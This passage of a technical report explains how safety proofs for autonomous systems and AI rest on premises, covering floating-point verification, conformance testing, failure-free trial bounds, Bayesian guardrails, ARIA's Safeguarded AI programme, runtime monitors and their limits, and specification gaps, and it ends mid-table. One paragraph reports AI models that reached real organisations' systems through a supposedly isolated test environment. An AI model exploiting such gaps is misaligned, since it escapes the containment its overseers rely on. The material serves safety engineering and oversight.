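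Jia and Rinard describe a way to make the order of addition irrelevant by restricting the numbers a network may use. If every input to a neuron and every weight is a multiple of 1/16, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the accumulated error stays below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact answer on any machine. Developers would have to train networks under this restriction, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

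### How large the networks can be

The size of network that verifiers can handle depends on how closely the proof describes the deployed system.

| What the proof describes | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A network in exact arithmetic (VNN-COMP 2026) | about 100 to 138 million parameters | the best tool settled 94% of the main track's questions |
| A 32-bit network, with any order of addition (Murray) | up to about 4 million weights | 19% to 96% of test inputs certified |
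| A C program (Manino and colleagues) | up to 170,000 parameters | 11% correct verdicts on average |

The competition's largest network, the image classifier VGG16, accounted for only 18 questions, and a network's inclusion doesn't mean any tool succeeded on it. The number of parameters (weights and biases) is only a rough guide to difficulty, which depends heavily on how many neurons apply a non-linear function. The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues say that networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge for verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

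Lipschitz bounds take so little computation that researchers have recently applied them to models with billions of parameters, but those certificates also assume exact arithmetic. Murray knows of only one other public verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding in networks the size of those in Murray's tests.

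## Testing environment models against data

Engineers can check a model of a warehouse floor or a pedestrian only by comparing it with measurements, because no manual defines how these should behave, as chip makers' manuals do for processors. If they find no errors, they can use statistics to put an upper bound on how often the model fails, but the bound applies only to conditions like those tested.

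### Conformance testing

The equations for the warehouse robot give a single stopping distance, 1.4 m, but real stops will differ by a few centimetres because brakes and floors vary. A usable model therefore allows a range of behaviour, and engineers use conformance testing to check that the real machine stays inside that range.

1. They state what the model allows. Suppose the brakes take between 0.1 and 0.2 s to act and then slow the robot at between 2 and 2.6 m/s². From 2 m/s, the robot may stop anywhere between 0.97 m and 1.40 m.
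2. They record real stops, logging the robot's position many times a second.
3. They check that every recorded position lies inside the range that the model allows at that moment.
4. If a run falls outside, they widen the model or restrict the conditions in which the proof applies.
5. They redo the proof with the new model.

Suppose one stop, on a worn patch near the loading bay, takes 1.46 m. If the brakes took 0.2 s to act, the robot slowed at only 1.89 m/s². The engineers could lower the model's limit to 1.85 m/s². The longest stop is then 1.48 m, and the proof still holds because the robot starts to brake at 1.5 m. A more cautious limit of 1.8 m/s² makes the longest stop 1.51 m, and the proof fails. The engineers would then have to make the robot brake earlier, drive more slowly or stay away from the loading bay.

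A wider model is more often true, but it lets engineers prove less. For example, a model that allows any deceleration can never be wrong, but engineers can't use it to prove anything about stopping. They can restrict the conditions instead, but that adds a premise somebody has to enforce, such as "the robot never enters the loading bay."

The positions a model allows at a given moment form its reachable set. If these sets always contain every position the real system can reach, the model is reachset-conformant, and a proof that the model never enters a dangerous region also holds for the real system. According to Lützow and Althoff's *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the real system. They add that nobody has a complete set of a real system's behaviours, so measurements have to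 be used instead.

Proofs about how one moment relates to another need a stricter test than reachset conformance, called trace conformance, which checks whether the model can produce the whole recorded sequence. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum that a small disturbance moves to one side, where it stays for the next two measurements. In the model, it is on the left both times or on the right both times. A recording that jumps from left to right passes the reachset test, because the model allows either side at each measurement, but fails trace conformance, because the model can't produce that sequence. Trace conformance generally requires a wider model.

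### A car brake on a test bench

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the reachset method on a car's brake. A hydraulic unit pressed the pads against the disc, and instruments recorded the pressure and the braking torque. The model had to predict both from the pressure the controller requested. This was difficult because friction changes with temperature, wear and whatever is on the disc.

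The researchers recorded eight runs. Each began with 20 gentler brake applications to bring the surfaces into a known state and ended with one hard stop from the equivalent of 100 km/h, measured 100 times over 1.5 s. Five runs were dry throughout. In the others, the researchers sprayed water during the preparation, sprayed it during the hard stop, or wetted the disc and left it to corrode for several days beforehand.

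They first fitted one ordinary model, which makes a single prediction, to six of the runs. Its mean squared error for pressure was roughly 8 to 16 times that of models fitted to each run separately, so no single set of exact equations described the brake well in all conditions. They then added a range of uncertainty at six places in the equations. An optimisation program found the smallest ranges for which the reachable sets contained every measurement from the six runs, and three of these ranges were zero.

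The two held-back runs also fell inside the sets. This was a fairly mild test, since both were dry and the fitted data already included the wet and corroded runs. Holding back the corroded run would have shown more about how the model performs under a condition missing from the fitted data.

Next, the researchers doubled one of the pressure controller's settings and recorded a ninth run. Between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the stop, the pressure rose faster than the model allowed. They kept the equations and recalculated the ranges. Two of the ranges grew, from 1.30 to 1.71 and from 0.27 to 0.73. They let the old ranges shrink by at most 1%, because a single new run was too little evidence to discard what the earlier ones had shown. If a team changes a system and has no new measurements yet, Lützow and colleagues suggest widening the ranges by engineering judgement, but they point out that this provides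 no statistical guarantee.

They also proved that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. If a machine has three parts, and each comes in four versions, engineers can test 12 parts instead of 64 complete machines. The combined model includes the worst case for every part at once, so it would cover the warehouse robot's combination of a slow brake and a slippery floor. Such a model is usually wider than one fitted to the whole machine, since the worst cases of different parts may never occur together.

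### Bounds from trials without a failure

Suppose each stop has the same probability *p* of falling outside the model, independently of the others. The probability that *N* stops all stay inside is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If this is smaller than some small number δ, such a clean record would be surprising, so engineers can reject that value of *p* with confidence 1 − δ. Solving (1 − *p*)ᴺ = δ gives an upper limit on the violation rate of about

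ln(1/δ) / *N*

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. If the robot makes 3,000 stops without a violation, the violation rate is therefore below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 violations in a million stops.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% more than doubles the number of good stops needed, from 3,000 to about 6,900, but making the limit on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. To support an ε of one in a million in Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ at 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million trials without a violation.

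The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show this with 95% confidence, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it. If one person died along the way, the same confidence would require about 435 million miles. Measuring the cars' fatality rate to within 20%, which requires roughly 96 deaths, would take 8.8 billion miles.

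Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene. They write that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The formula supports this with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles.

A proof can reduce the testing needed, because engineers can test its premises separately. A million miles of driving tests a car only in the situations it meets, whereas a friction limit measured on a test bench supports the proof in every traffic situation it covers, as long as the brakes and roads are like those tested. Measurements also show how close each trial came to the limit. If the robot's deceleration never fell below 2.4 m/s² in 3,000 stops, its engineers have more reason for confidence than if it often came close to the limit of 2 m/s². To infer a lower violation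 rate, though, they would have to assume something about how the rare low values are distributed.

The formula applies to a model that the engineers fixed before the trials. If they adjusted it to fit the same runs, some of the agreement is their own doing. For a model with *d* adjustable ranges, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff prove that a new run conforms with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence at least

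1 − Σ C(*N*, *i*) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *N*. With one adjustable range, this matches the formula for trials without a failure. Each additional range weakens the result as much as one observed violation would. With five ranges, the robot would need about 9,150 recorded stops to reach the 0.1% limit that 3,000 stops gave before.

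Their own example, the pendulum, also has five ranges. With 500 recorded runs, a new run conforms with at least 95% probability, at a confidence above 99.9999%. A 98% probability would require about 1,160 runs. They tested the theorem by fitting 2,400 models to simulated data. Five fell short of the coverage guaranteed at 99% confidence, and the theorem allows up to 24.

For the brake, the same theory gives a much weaker result. Average coverage is at least 1 − *d*/(*N* + 1), so fitting six ranges to six runs guarantees average coverage of about 14% at best. Lützow and colleagues say that eight runs are enough to demonstrate the method, but that a useful guarantee would need many more runs over a broader range of conditions.

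### Trials that differ from real use

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Testing 3,000 stops on one dry afternoon doesn't meet this assumption, because every stop shares that day's floor conditions. Choosing the test runs deliberately, for instance to strain the machine, doesn't solve the problem. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff note that the bound then applies to runs chosen in the same way and not to ordinary operation.

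The system itself can also change the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A million safe miles recorded before that change would then no longer support the bound.

If engineers can estimate how much the conditions differ, they can add the difference to the bound. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event. The violation rate in use can exceed the rate in testing by at most this distance. If 2% of the robot's real stops are on a freshly mopped floor, and none of the tests were, the distance is 2% and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The new limit has to allow for every stop on the wet floor failing, because none were tested. The 2% is also an assumption, which the engineers might check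 against the cleaning schedule.

Simulators make this problem worse, because a team can run millions of trials overnight in conditions that differ from reality in unknown ways. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a robot arm designed to catch debris in space. Its developers had 20 requirements, such as choosing a valid grasping point and avoiding collisions, and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical test bed. The limits of the real hardware interfered with some requirements that the arm had appeared to meet in simulation.

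In 2022 Prithvi Akella, Wyatt Ubellacker and Aaron Ames published a method for quantifying the gap between a simulator and real hardware. They run the same commands on both, measure how much the results differ, and calculate a limit on the difference that holds with a stated probability. They then add that much uncertainty to the simulator and verify the controller against the modified simulator. They tested the method on small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot.

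The method reduces the need for real tests, but the number of real tests still limits the result. Suppose the warehouse robot's simulated stops never exceed 1.45 m in three million runs, and each of 300 real stops ends within 5 cm of the simulated stop for the same commands. A real stop can exceed 1.5 m only if the simulated distance exceeds 1.45 m or the two differ by more than 5 cm. The simulated runs limit the first probability to one in a million, but the 300 real stops limit the second only to 1%. The limit on the total is therefore about 1%, and more simulated runs would barely lower it.

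The premise can also become false after deployment, even if it was true during testing, so operators need ways to notice when conditions change.

### World models for AI systems

A braking robot needs a model of little more than brakes, floors and moving obstacles. The world models in guaranteed safe AI have to cover much more, and for many tasks nobody has written one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible approaches to building these models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the warehouse robot.

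| Level | World model | For the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | pictures of dry aisles |
| 1 | a trained simulator that works as a black box | a network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking how much credence it gives to models they trust | a generator that should rate the engineers' friction equations as likely |
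| 3 | causal models, perhaps written by AI, that experts have audited in full | braking equations that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | a model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of physical law | a model of tyres and floors derived from mechanics |
| 5 | none; the specification holds in every possible world | the software never requests more than 2 m/s |

The approaches can be mixed, for example by using a strict model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby. Levels 4 and 5 offer the most safety but are hard to reach for anything complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a model based on physics to require immense computation, and a specification that holds in every possible world can't refer to much outside the machine.

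For aircraft controllers and similar systems, engineers often write the model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous. The robot's braking equations come from mechanics, but the figure of 2 m/s² comes from test runs, and no proof connects it to the laws of physics.

Where the surroundings are too complicated for this, they propose having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that makes random choices to represent what might happen. Experts could read the code, but it might still predict badly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for vehicles and drones. AI models would draft the descriptions of a system and its assumptions, but developers should treat these drafts as proposals, check that each is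 consistent, trace it to the system's requirements and compare it with the system's observed behaviour.

Auditing and conformance testing find different mistakes. An expert reading the robot's model might notice that it leaves out people, which no number of test stops in an empty warehouse would reveal. The expert would probably not notice a friction figure that is 10% too high, but measurements would quickly show the error.

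Level 1 models are hard to audit because they have no readable parts. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that current learned world models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions and operating limits that a safety argument needs. For example, a model might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer needs to know what would happen if visibility alone got worse, and a correlation in past data may not answer that.

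People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving their behaviour unspecified instead of predicting it. If the robot's model allows a person to walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, the robot has to start braking 3.2 m away. This is the same trade-off as before. The model is very likely true, but the robot will spend much of its time stopping for people who were never going to cross its path. The approach also works only for simple physical behaviour. It is much more doubtful that anyone can model people's decisions or a whole society.

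### Bounding harm across many hypotheses

Engineers might not have to settle on one world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) explores starting with many hypotheses about how the world works and giving each a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. Before an AI system acts, a guardrail calculates the probability of harm under each hypothesis that is still plausible, and blocks the action if any of these probabilities is too high.

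This works because data rarely reduce the probability of the true hypothesis by a large factor. If that hypothesis is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ its probability never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives. A guardrail that keeps every hypothesis whose probability is at least δ times its prior will probably keep the true one. The highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps will then be at least as high as the true probability.

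Suppose there are two hypotheses about the warehouse robot's floor. The first, with a prior of 90%, is that one stop in a million fails. The second, with a prior of 10%, is that the floor is slippery and one stop in a hundred fails. If δ is 5%, the guardrail can drop the second hypothesis when its probability falls below 5% of its 10% prior, or 0.5%.

After 100 good stops, the slippery hypothesis has a probability of about 4%. Averaging over both hypotheses would put the risk of the next stop at about 0.04%, but the guardrail still uses the 1% risk from the slippery hypothesis. After about 310 good stops, it drops that hypothesis and its estimate falls to one in a million. That is close to the 300 stops that the formula for failure-free trials requires to show a failure rate below 1%.

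However, the reported risk falls to one in a million only because of which hypotheses are on the list. If a leaking forklift causes one stop in 200 to fail, the robot still has about a one in five chance of making 310 good stops. The guardrail would then report a risk of one in a million when the true risk is 5,000 times higher. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list.

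Adding hypotheses to the list, which is another way of widening a model, makes that premise more plausible. But the prior probabilities must add up to 1, so each hypothesis gets a smaller share. This lowers the threshold, and alarming hypotheses stay on the list for longer.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, exact Bayesian inference over world models is usually impossible to compute. They hope approximations will be good enough, such as those from neural networks trained to propose hypotheses in proportion to their probability. The approximations should improve with more computing power, but until they converge, the guardrail could miss a dangerous hypothesis that exact inference would have kept. Their accuracy is therefore another assumption to check.

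### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding tools for world models since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, using a "gatekeeper" that would require a mathematical guarantee for the AI's output relative to a world model.

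The plan has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Commercial AI systems would probably soon have many of the skills the programme had meant to develop, so ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning part. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18m for that work to building tools. She also writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

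ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, reports that ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22m on eight projects. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams already working on physical applications could finish their projects. The environment in the new projects will consist largely of processors, operating systems and attackers, so methods for testing models of processors will probably matter more than those for testing models of floors and brakes.

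The tools are still unfinished. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, listed on its *Safeguarded AI* page on the technical areas, to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Some of the projects have ended, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The languages should be able to express known probabilities, such as a floor that is wet for 2% of stops, and cases where nobody knows the probability. In May 2026 a reference definition of the languages was still a goal. ARIA also wants software that helps people find hidden assumptions in a model, and software that checks new observations against the model while a system is running. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

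The programme's most developed work on modelling a complicated real-world environment is on pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described. The interviews put expert knowledge into the models, and the next step is to compare the models' predictions with real deliveries. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* describes pilots with companies that could provide such data, but neither HASH nor ARIA gives figures for the models' predictive accuracy. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether ARIA will hold another funding round for applications in 2027, which could include more physical systems.

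## Monitoring premises during operation

A runtime monitor checks whether a premise still holds during operation. It can catch changes that happen after testing. In an example by Krentsel and colleagues, a driver update leaves a program on a graphics processor with too little memory to run. A monitor helps most when engineers can show that the guarantee holds as long as the check passes, and the system can do something safe if it fails.

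### Deriving a check from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors automatically from verified models. The paper's running example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the amount of water *x* at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow *f*, which can be at most 1 litre per second in or out. If the tank holds *m* litres, the controller may fill it no faster than (*m* − *x*)/ε, so that the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. With 9 litres in a 10-litre tank and up to 2 seconds between measurements, the limit is 0.5 litres per second.

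1. Engineers prove that the model is safe, meaning that every run from a permitted starting state keeps the water between 0 and *m*.
2. They give a theorem prover a second claim, that the model could have produced a certain pair of consecutive measurements.
3. The prover can't settle this claim without knowing the measurements, but it can reduce the claim to simple arithmetic.
4. That arithmetic becomes the monitor. During operation, a computer fills in the real measurements and checks whether the conditions are true.

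For the tank, the conditions are

−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺, *x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the earlier measurement, *x*⁺ the later one, *f*⁺ the flow between them and *t*⁺ the time that passed. The first condition checks the controller's choice, and the second checks the physics. If the tank held 6 litres and the controller let in 0.5 litres per second for 2 seconds, it should now hold 7 litres. A reading of 7.3 litres would fail the second condition, perhaps because a valve has stuck.

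Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system started in a permitted state and every consecutive pair of measurements has passed, the system is safe now. The pairs form a single run of the model, and the safety proof covers every run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, says that the latest measured state inherits the proof. The controller's software needs no proof, so it could be a neural network.

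The derived conditions can fail before the tank overflows, so monitoring them can raise the alarm while there is still time to close a valve. Monitoring the safety condition directly would be simpler, but the alarm would come only once the tank had overflowed.

Taken literally, the second condition would fail almost every time, because no sensor is exact. Engineers therefore include the expected sensor errors, clock drift and disturbances in the model and derive the monitor from that model. As with conformance testing, a model that allows for larger deviations causes fewer false alarms but lets them prove less. Mitsch and Platzer also account for rounding in the monitor's arithmetic by calculating with intervals that contain the exact values. This can make the monitor stricter but never more lenient.

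### Monitors for the braking robot

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The table applies them to the warehouse robot, with a sensor reading every 0.05 s.

| Monitor | When it runs | Check on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | before a command reaches the motors | the robot drives on only if the nearest obstacle is more than 1.5 m away |
| Prediction monitor | before a command reaches the motors | the robot could still stop in time if it braked less strongly than the model predicts, within a stated limit |
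| Model monitor | after each new reading | once the brakes act, the speed falls by at least 0.1 m/s between readings |

The 1.5 m in the first row is the 1.4 m needed to stop plus the 0.1 m the robot covers before its next reading. If the prediction monitor allows for a deceleration as low as 1.8 m/s², stopping takes 1.51 m, so the robot has to begin stopping at 1.61 m.

When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over and performs an action that engineers have proved safe in the model. For the robot, that action is to brake fully. This arrangement, called Simplex, is older than ModelPlex. Zheng and colleagues recommend it for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. A learned controller operates the vehicle or drone, and a verified one takes over when a monitor detects a problem.

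Suppose the robot approaches an obstacle on a freshly mopped floor, where it can brake at only 1 m/s². It begins the stop 1.5 m from the obstacle, and the brakes act 0.2 s later, with 1.1 m to go. At the next reading its speed is 1.95 m/s instead of the expected 1.90 m/s, so the model monitor raises an alarm. The robot now has 1.00 m left and needs 1.90 m to stop. The fallback is full braking, which the robot is already doing, so it hits the obstacle as fast as it would have without a monitor. The proof that full braking is safe relied on the same false premise about the floor.

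Sensor errors can delay the alarm further. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.03 m/s, the monitor has to tolerate an error of 0.06 m/s in the difference between two readings. It is then certain to detect the wet floor only when the readings are 0.15 s apart.

The alarm still helps with the next stop, because the robot can then keep to 1.5 m/s until someone dries the floor. From that speed it stops within 1.43 m even when braking at only 1 m/s². It could also test its brakes briefly on entering each aisle, before any obstacle is near, but this would not reveal a puddle further along.

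The prediction monitor would prevent the collision if its limit covered wet floors. The robot would then have to start braking at 2.5 m on every floor, the same distance as under the cautious world model. Mitsch and Platzer explain that some limit is unavoidable, since no controller can guarantee safety if reality may differ from the model by an unlimited amount. The limit is a new premise that someone has to justify with measurements.

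### Betting against a statistical premise

ModelPlex checks equations of motion, but many guarantees about machine learning depend on the premise that the data distribution does not shift. This premise concerns the pattern in a large amount of data, so no pair of measurements can violate it. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tests it with a conformal test martingale, which is a running bet that the premise is false.

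The exact premise is exchangeability, which means the order of the data carries no information. Suppose the robot's neural network estimates distances, and once per trip the robot checks an estimate against a laser measurement.

1. The robot gives each estimate a score, here the size of its error.
2. It calculates what share of all the scores so far, including those from testing, are at least as large as the new one. This share is called a p-value. An error larger than 90% of the others has a p-value of about 0.1.
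3. A bettor who started with a capital of 1 bets that the next p-value will be low. One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.
4. The robot raises an alarm if the capital reaches 100.

If the order carries no information, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever the earlier p-values were. The multiplier then averages exactly 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality implies that the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the robot runs. If the lighting fails and every later error falls in the larger half, the capital grows a hundredfold in about 21 trips.

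The bettor must use only the p-values because, according to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a bet that uses the full data and stays fair under exchangeability almost surely never gains anything. In practice the bettor doesn't know which way the data will shift, so Vovk and colleagues split the capital between betting on low values, betting on high values and not betting.

They tested the method by training models to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then switching to red wines, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. With a small neural network and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay before an alarm was 55 red wines. When they scored only the size of each error and ignored its direction, the delay rose to 88. For another type of model, the same change in scoring raised the delay from 156 to 720, and at least a quarter of the runs reached the end of their 1,000 red wines without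 an alarm. The limit on false alarms holds for any score, but the speed of detection depends heavily on which score is used. A long period without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the data haven't changed.

The bettor also tends to lose money while nothing changes. If the capital has shrunk to 0.0001 after a quiet year, it has to grow a millionfold before the alarm sounds. One remedy, called CUSUM, compares the capital with its lowest earlier value. It can't keep the 1% limit on false alarms, because it will eventually raise one if it runs for long enough. With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 observations.

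The robot can't bet on every camera image, because consecutive images look alike. Their order therefore carries information even on a normal day, and the bet could win when nothing in the warehouse has changed. Making only one comparison per trip avoids most of this problem but slows detection.

Many changes in the data are harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital's patients become somewhat younger, the predictions may stay reliable, because the training data included many young patients and their risk is easier to predict. But a new microbe that is unusually severe in children would make the predictions wrong. An ordinary conformal test may raise an alarm in both cases.

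WATCH adds a second bet that uses only the inputs, such as the patients' ages. If this bet detects a change, the system gives more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones, and the main bet continues with the adjusted p-values. An alarm from the main bet then means reweighting wasn't enough, for example because the new patients are much older than any in the training data. If the main bet raises an alarm while the inputs look normal, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as with the new microbe. The adjustment adds another premise, that the estimated weights are accurate.

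### Combining several monitors

A guarantee usually depends on several premises, and a monitor may only be able to estimate the probability that each one holds. Suppose the robot's monitors give a probability of 0.99 that the brakes work as modelled, 0.95 that the floor is dry enough and 0.98 that the sensor is accurate. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three hold is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.922

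If the three premises aren't independent, the probability that all of them hold is between 0.92 and 0.95. It is at least 0.92 because the chance that any premise fails is at most 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.08, and it can't exceed 0.95, the probability of the least certain premise. Dependence makes little difference here because every probability is close to 1. If each were 0.7, assuming independence would give 0.343, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

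In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues tested premise monitoring on two simulated machines steered by neural networks. They first verified each machine under two premises, one about its state and one about whether it behaved as modelled. They built a monitor for each premise and adjusted its output to match how often the premise had been true in recorded runs. They then combined the two outputs, for example by multiplying them.

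The first machine was a car with a weak engine that had to climb a hill within 110 steps. In some of its 2,002 runs, the hill was steeper than the model allowed. The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. In about a third of its 194 runs, a fin got stuck.

The table shows how well the monitors separated safe runs from unsafe ones. The score is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe run a higher value than a randomly chosen unsafe run, so guessing would score 0.5.

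| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State premise alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model premise alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors helped in both cases, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. The premises were also well chosen, since the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6% when at least one premise was false. If the machines had usually stayed safe anyway, the alarms would have been poor warnings of danger.

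Overconfidence is a more serious problem than underconfidence in a safety monitor. Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the combined outputs into ten bands. In the worst band for each machine, the average stated confidence was about 18 percentage points higher than the share of cases that turned out safe. They then retuned the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. This solved the problem for the underwater vehicle but barely changed the result for the car, because one of the car's monitors became less cautious when its confidence was highest. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors to give early warnings, not to make the final decision about safety.

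The 0.92 in the robot example has the same weakness. It allows for any dependence between the premises, but not for errors in the three probabilities. If the floor monitor reports a 0.95 probability that the floor is dry enough, but the floor is dry enough in only 80% of such cases, the guaranteed figure falls to 0.77.

### Revising the model after an alarm

A fallback deals with the immediate danger, but the false premise remains in the proof until someone corrects it. Krentsel and colleagues describe an assurance-revision loop for making such corrections. It starts when evidence from testing or operation weakens confidence in a system, even if no one has been harmed.

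1. The team saves the evidence needed to reproduce what happened.
2. It works out whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the environment model, the evaluator or a safeguard.
3. It corrects whatever was at fault.
4. It repeats the development and verification of the program.
5. It releases the new version gradually, with limits on possible harm, conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover.

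After the collision on the wet floor, the robot's team would save the speed log and find that the environment model was wrong. The team could lower the assumed deceleration to 1 m/s², redo the proof, and try the new version on one robot before updating the others. If the workers instead complained that the robot stops too close to their knees, the team would have to change the specification. Krentsel and colleagues also suggest monitoring the key-value store that didn't store its values by comparing each returned value with the one originally written.

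They want AI agents that write software to supply a monitor for every important observable premise. A monitor derived from an incomplete model can omit whatever the model omits, so they also want people to review the monitors and add independent measurements. Each alert should trigger a response chosen in advance, such as stopping a release or restoring the previous version. AI agents can do much of the routine work, but accountable people should keep authority over decisions with serious consequences.

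Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. A misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated environment to the internet. Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating isolation as a premise that engineers verify before a test and monitor while it runs.

### What monitors cannot do

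Monitors can't observe every premise. If a forklift has left its fork raised above the robot's field of view, the robot's measurements don't change, and every check passes until the robot hits the fork. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can't measure everything in their model, but this doesn't help with the fork, which isn't in the robot's model. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem allows quantities outside the model to change freely, which is harmless for quantities like the temperature of the water in the tank. Engineers have to decide which quantities they can safely ignore, and the monitor can't check that decision.

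A monitor may detect a false premise too late. The bet on the robot's distance estimates needs about 21 trips to raise an alarm, and any of those trips could end in a collision. A fallback also needs a safe state to return to. The robot can usually stop and wait, but a program that has sent out a secret key can't take it back.

Monitors also have premises of their own. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) remove some of them by producing controllers and monitors as verified executable programs, which they tried on ordinary robot hardware. But the monitors still depend on accurate sensors. If the robot measures its speed by counting wheel turns and its wheels lock on the wet floor, the reading drops to zero while the robot is still sliding. The model monitor's check then passes, because the speed seems to have fallen by more than enough. An accelerometer could expose the error,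 but somebody would have to check the accelerometer too. Ruchkin and colleagues leave monitoring the monitors' own assumptions as a long-term goal, but however many monitors engineers add, people will still have to judge the premises of the last one.

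## Checking that the specification says what was meant

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a proof can succeed for a useless program. The usual repair is to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. But if "the same items" ignores repetition, a program given 3, 1, 3 may return 1, 3, so the specification has to require that every item appears as often in the output as in the input.

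A proof checker can't detect this kind of requirement gap, so engineers test the specification itself, much as they would a program. A program's specification usually consists of a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for those inputs. Either can be too loose or too strict. An overly loose postcondition lets wrong programs pass, as in the sorting example. An overly strict precondition is easier to overlook, because the proof still succeeds but doesn't cover some inputs that people will supply.

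### Running the specification on examples

The most direct check is to take inputs and outputs that people have already labelled right or wrong and test whether the specification agrees with the labels. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of example. It illustrates them with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number isn't there.

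| Example | The specification should | A faulty specification that this exposes |
|---|---|---|
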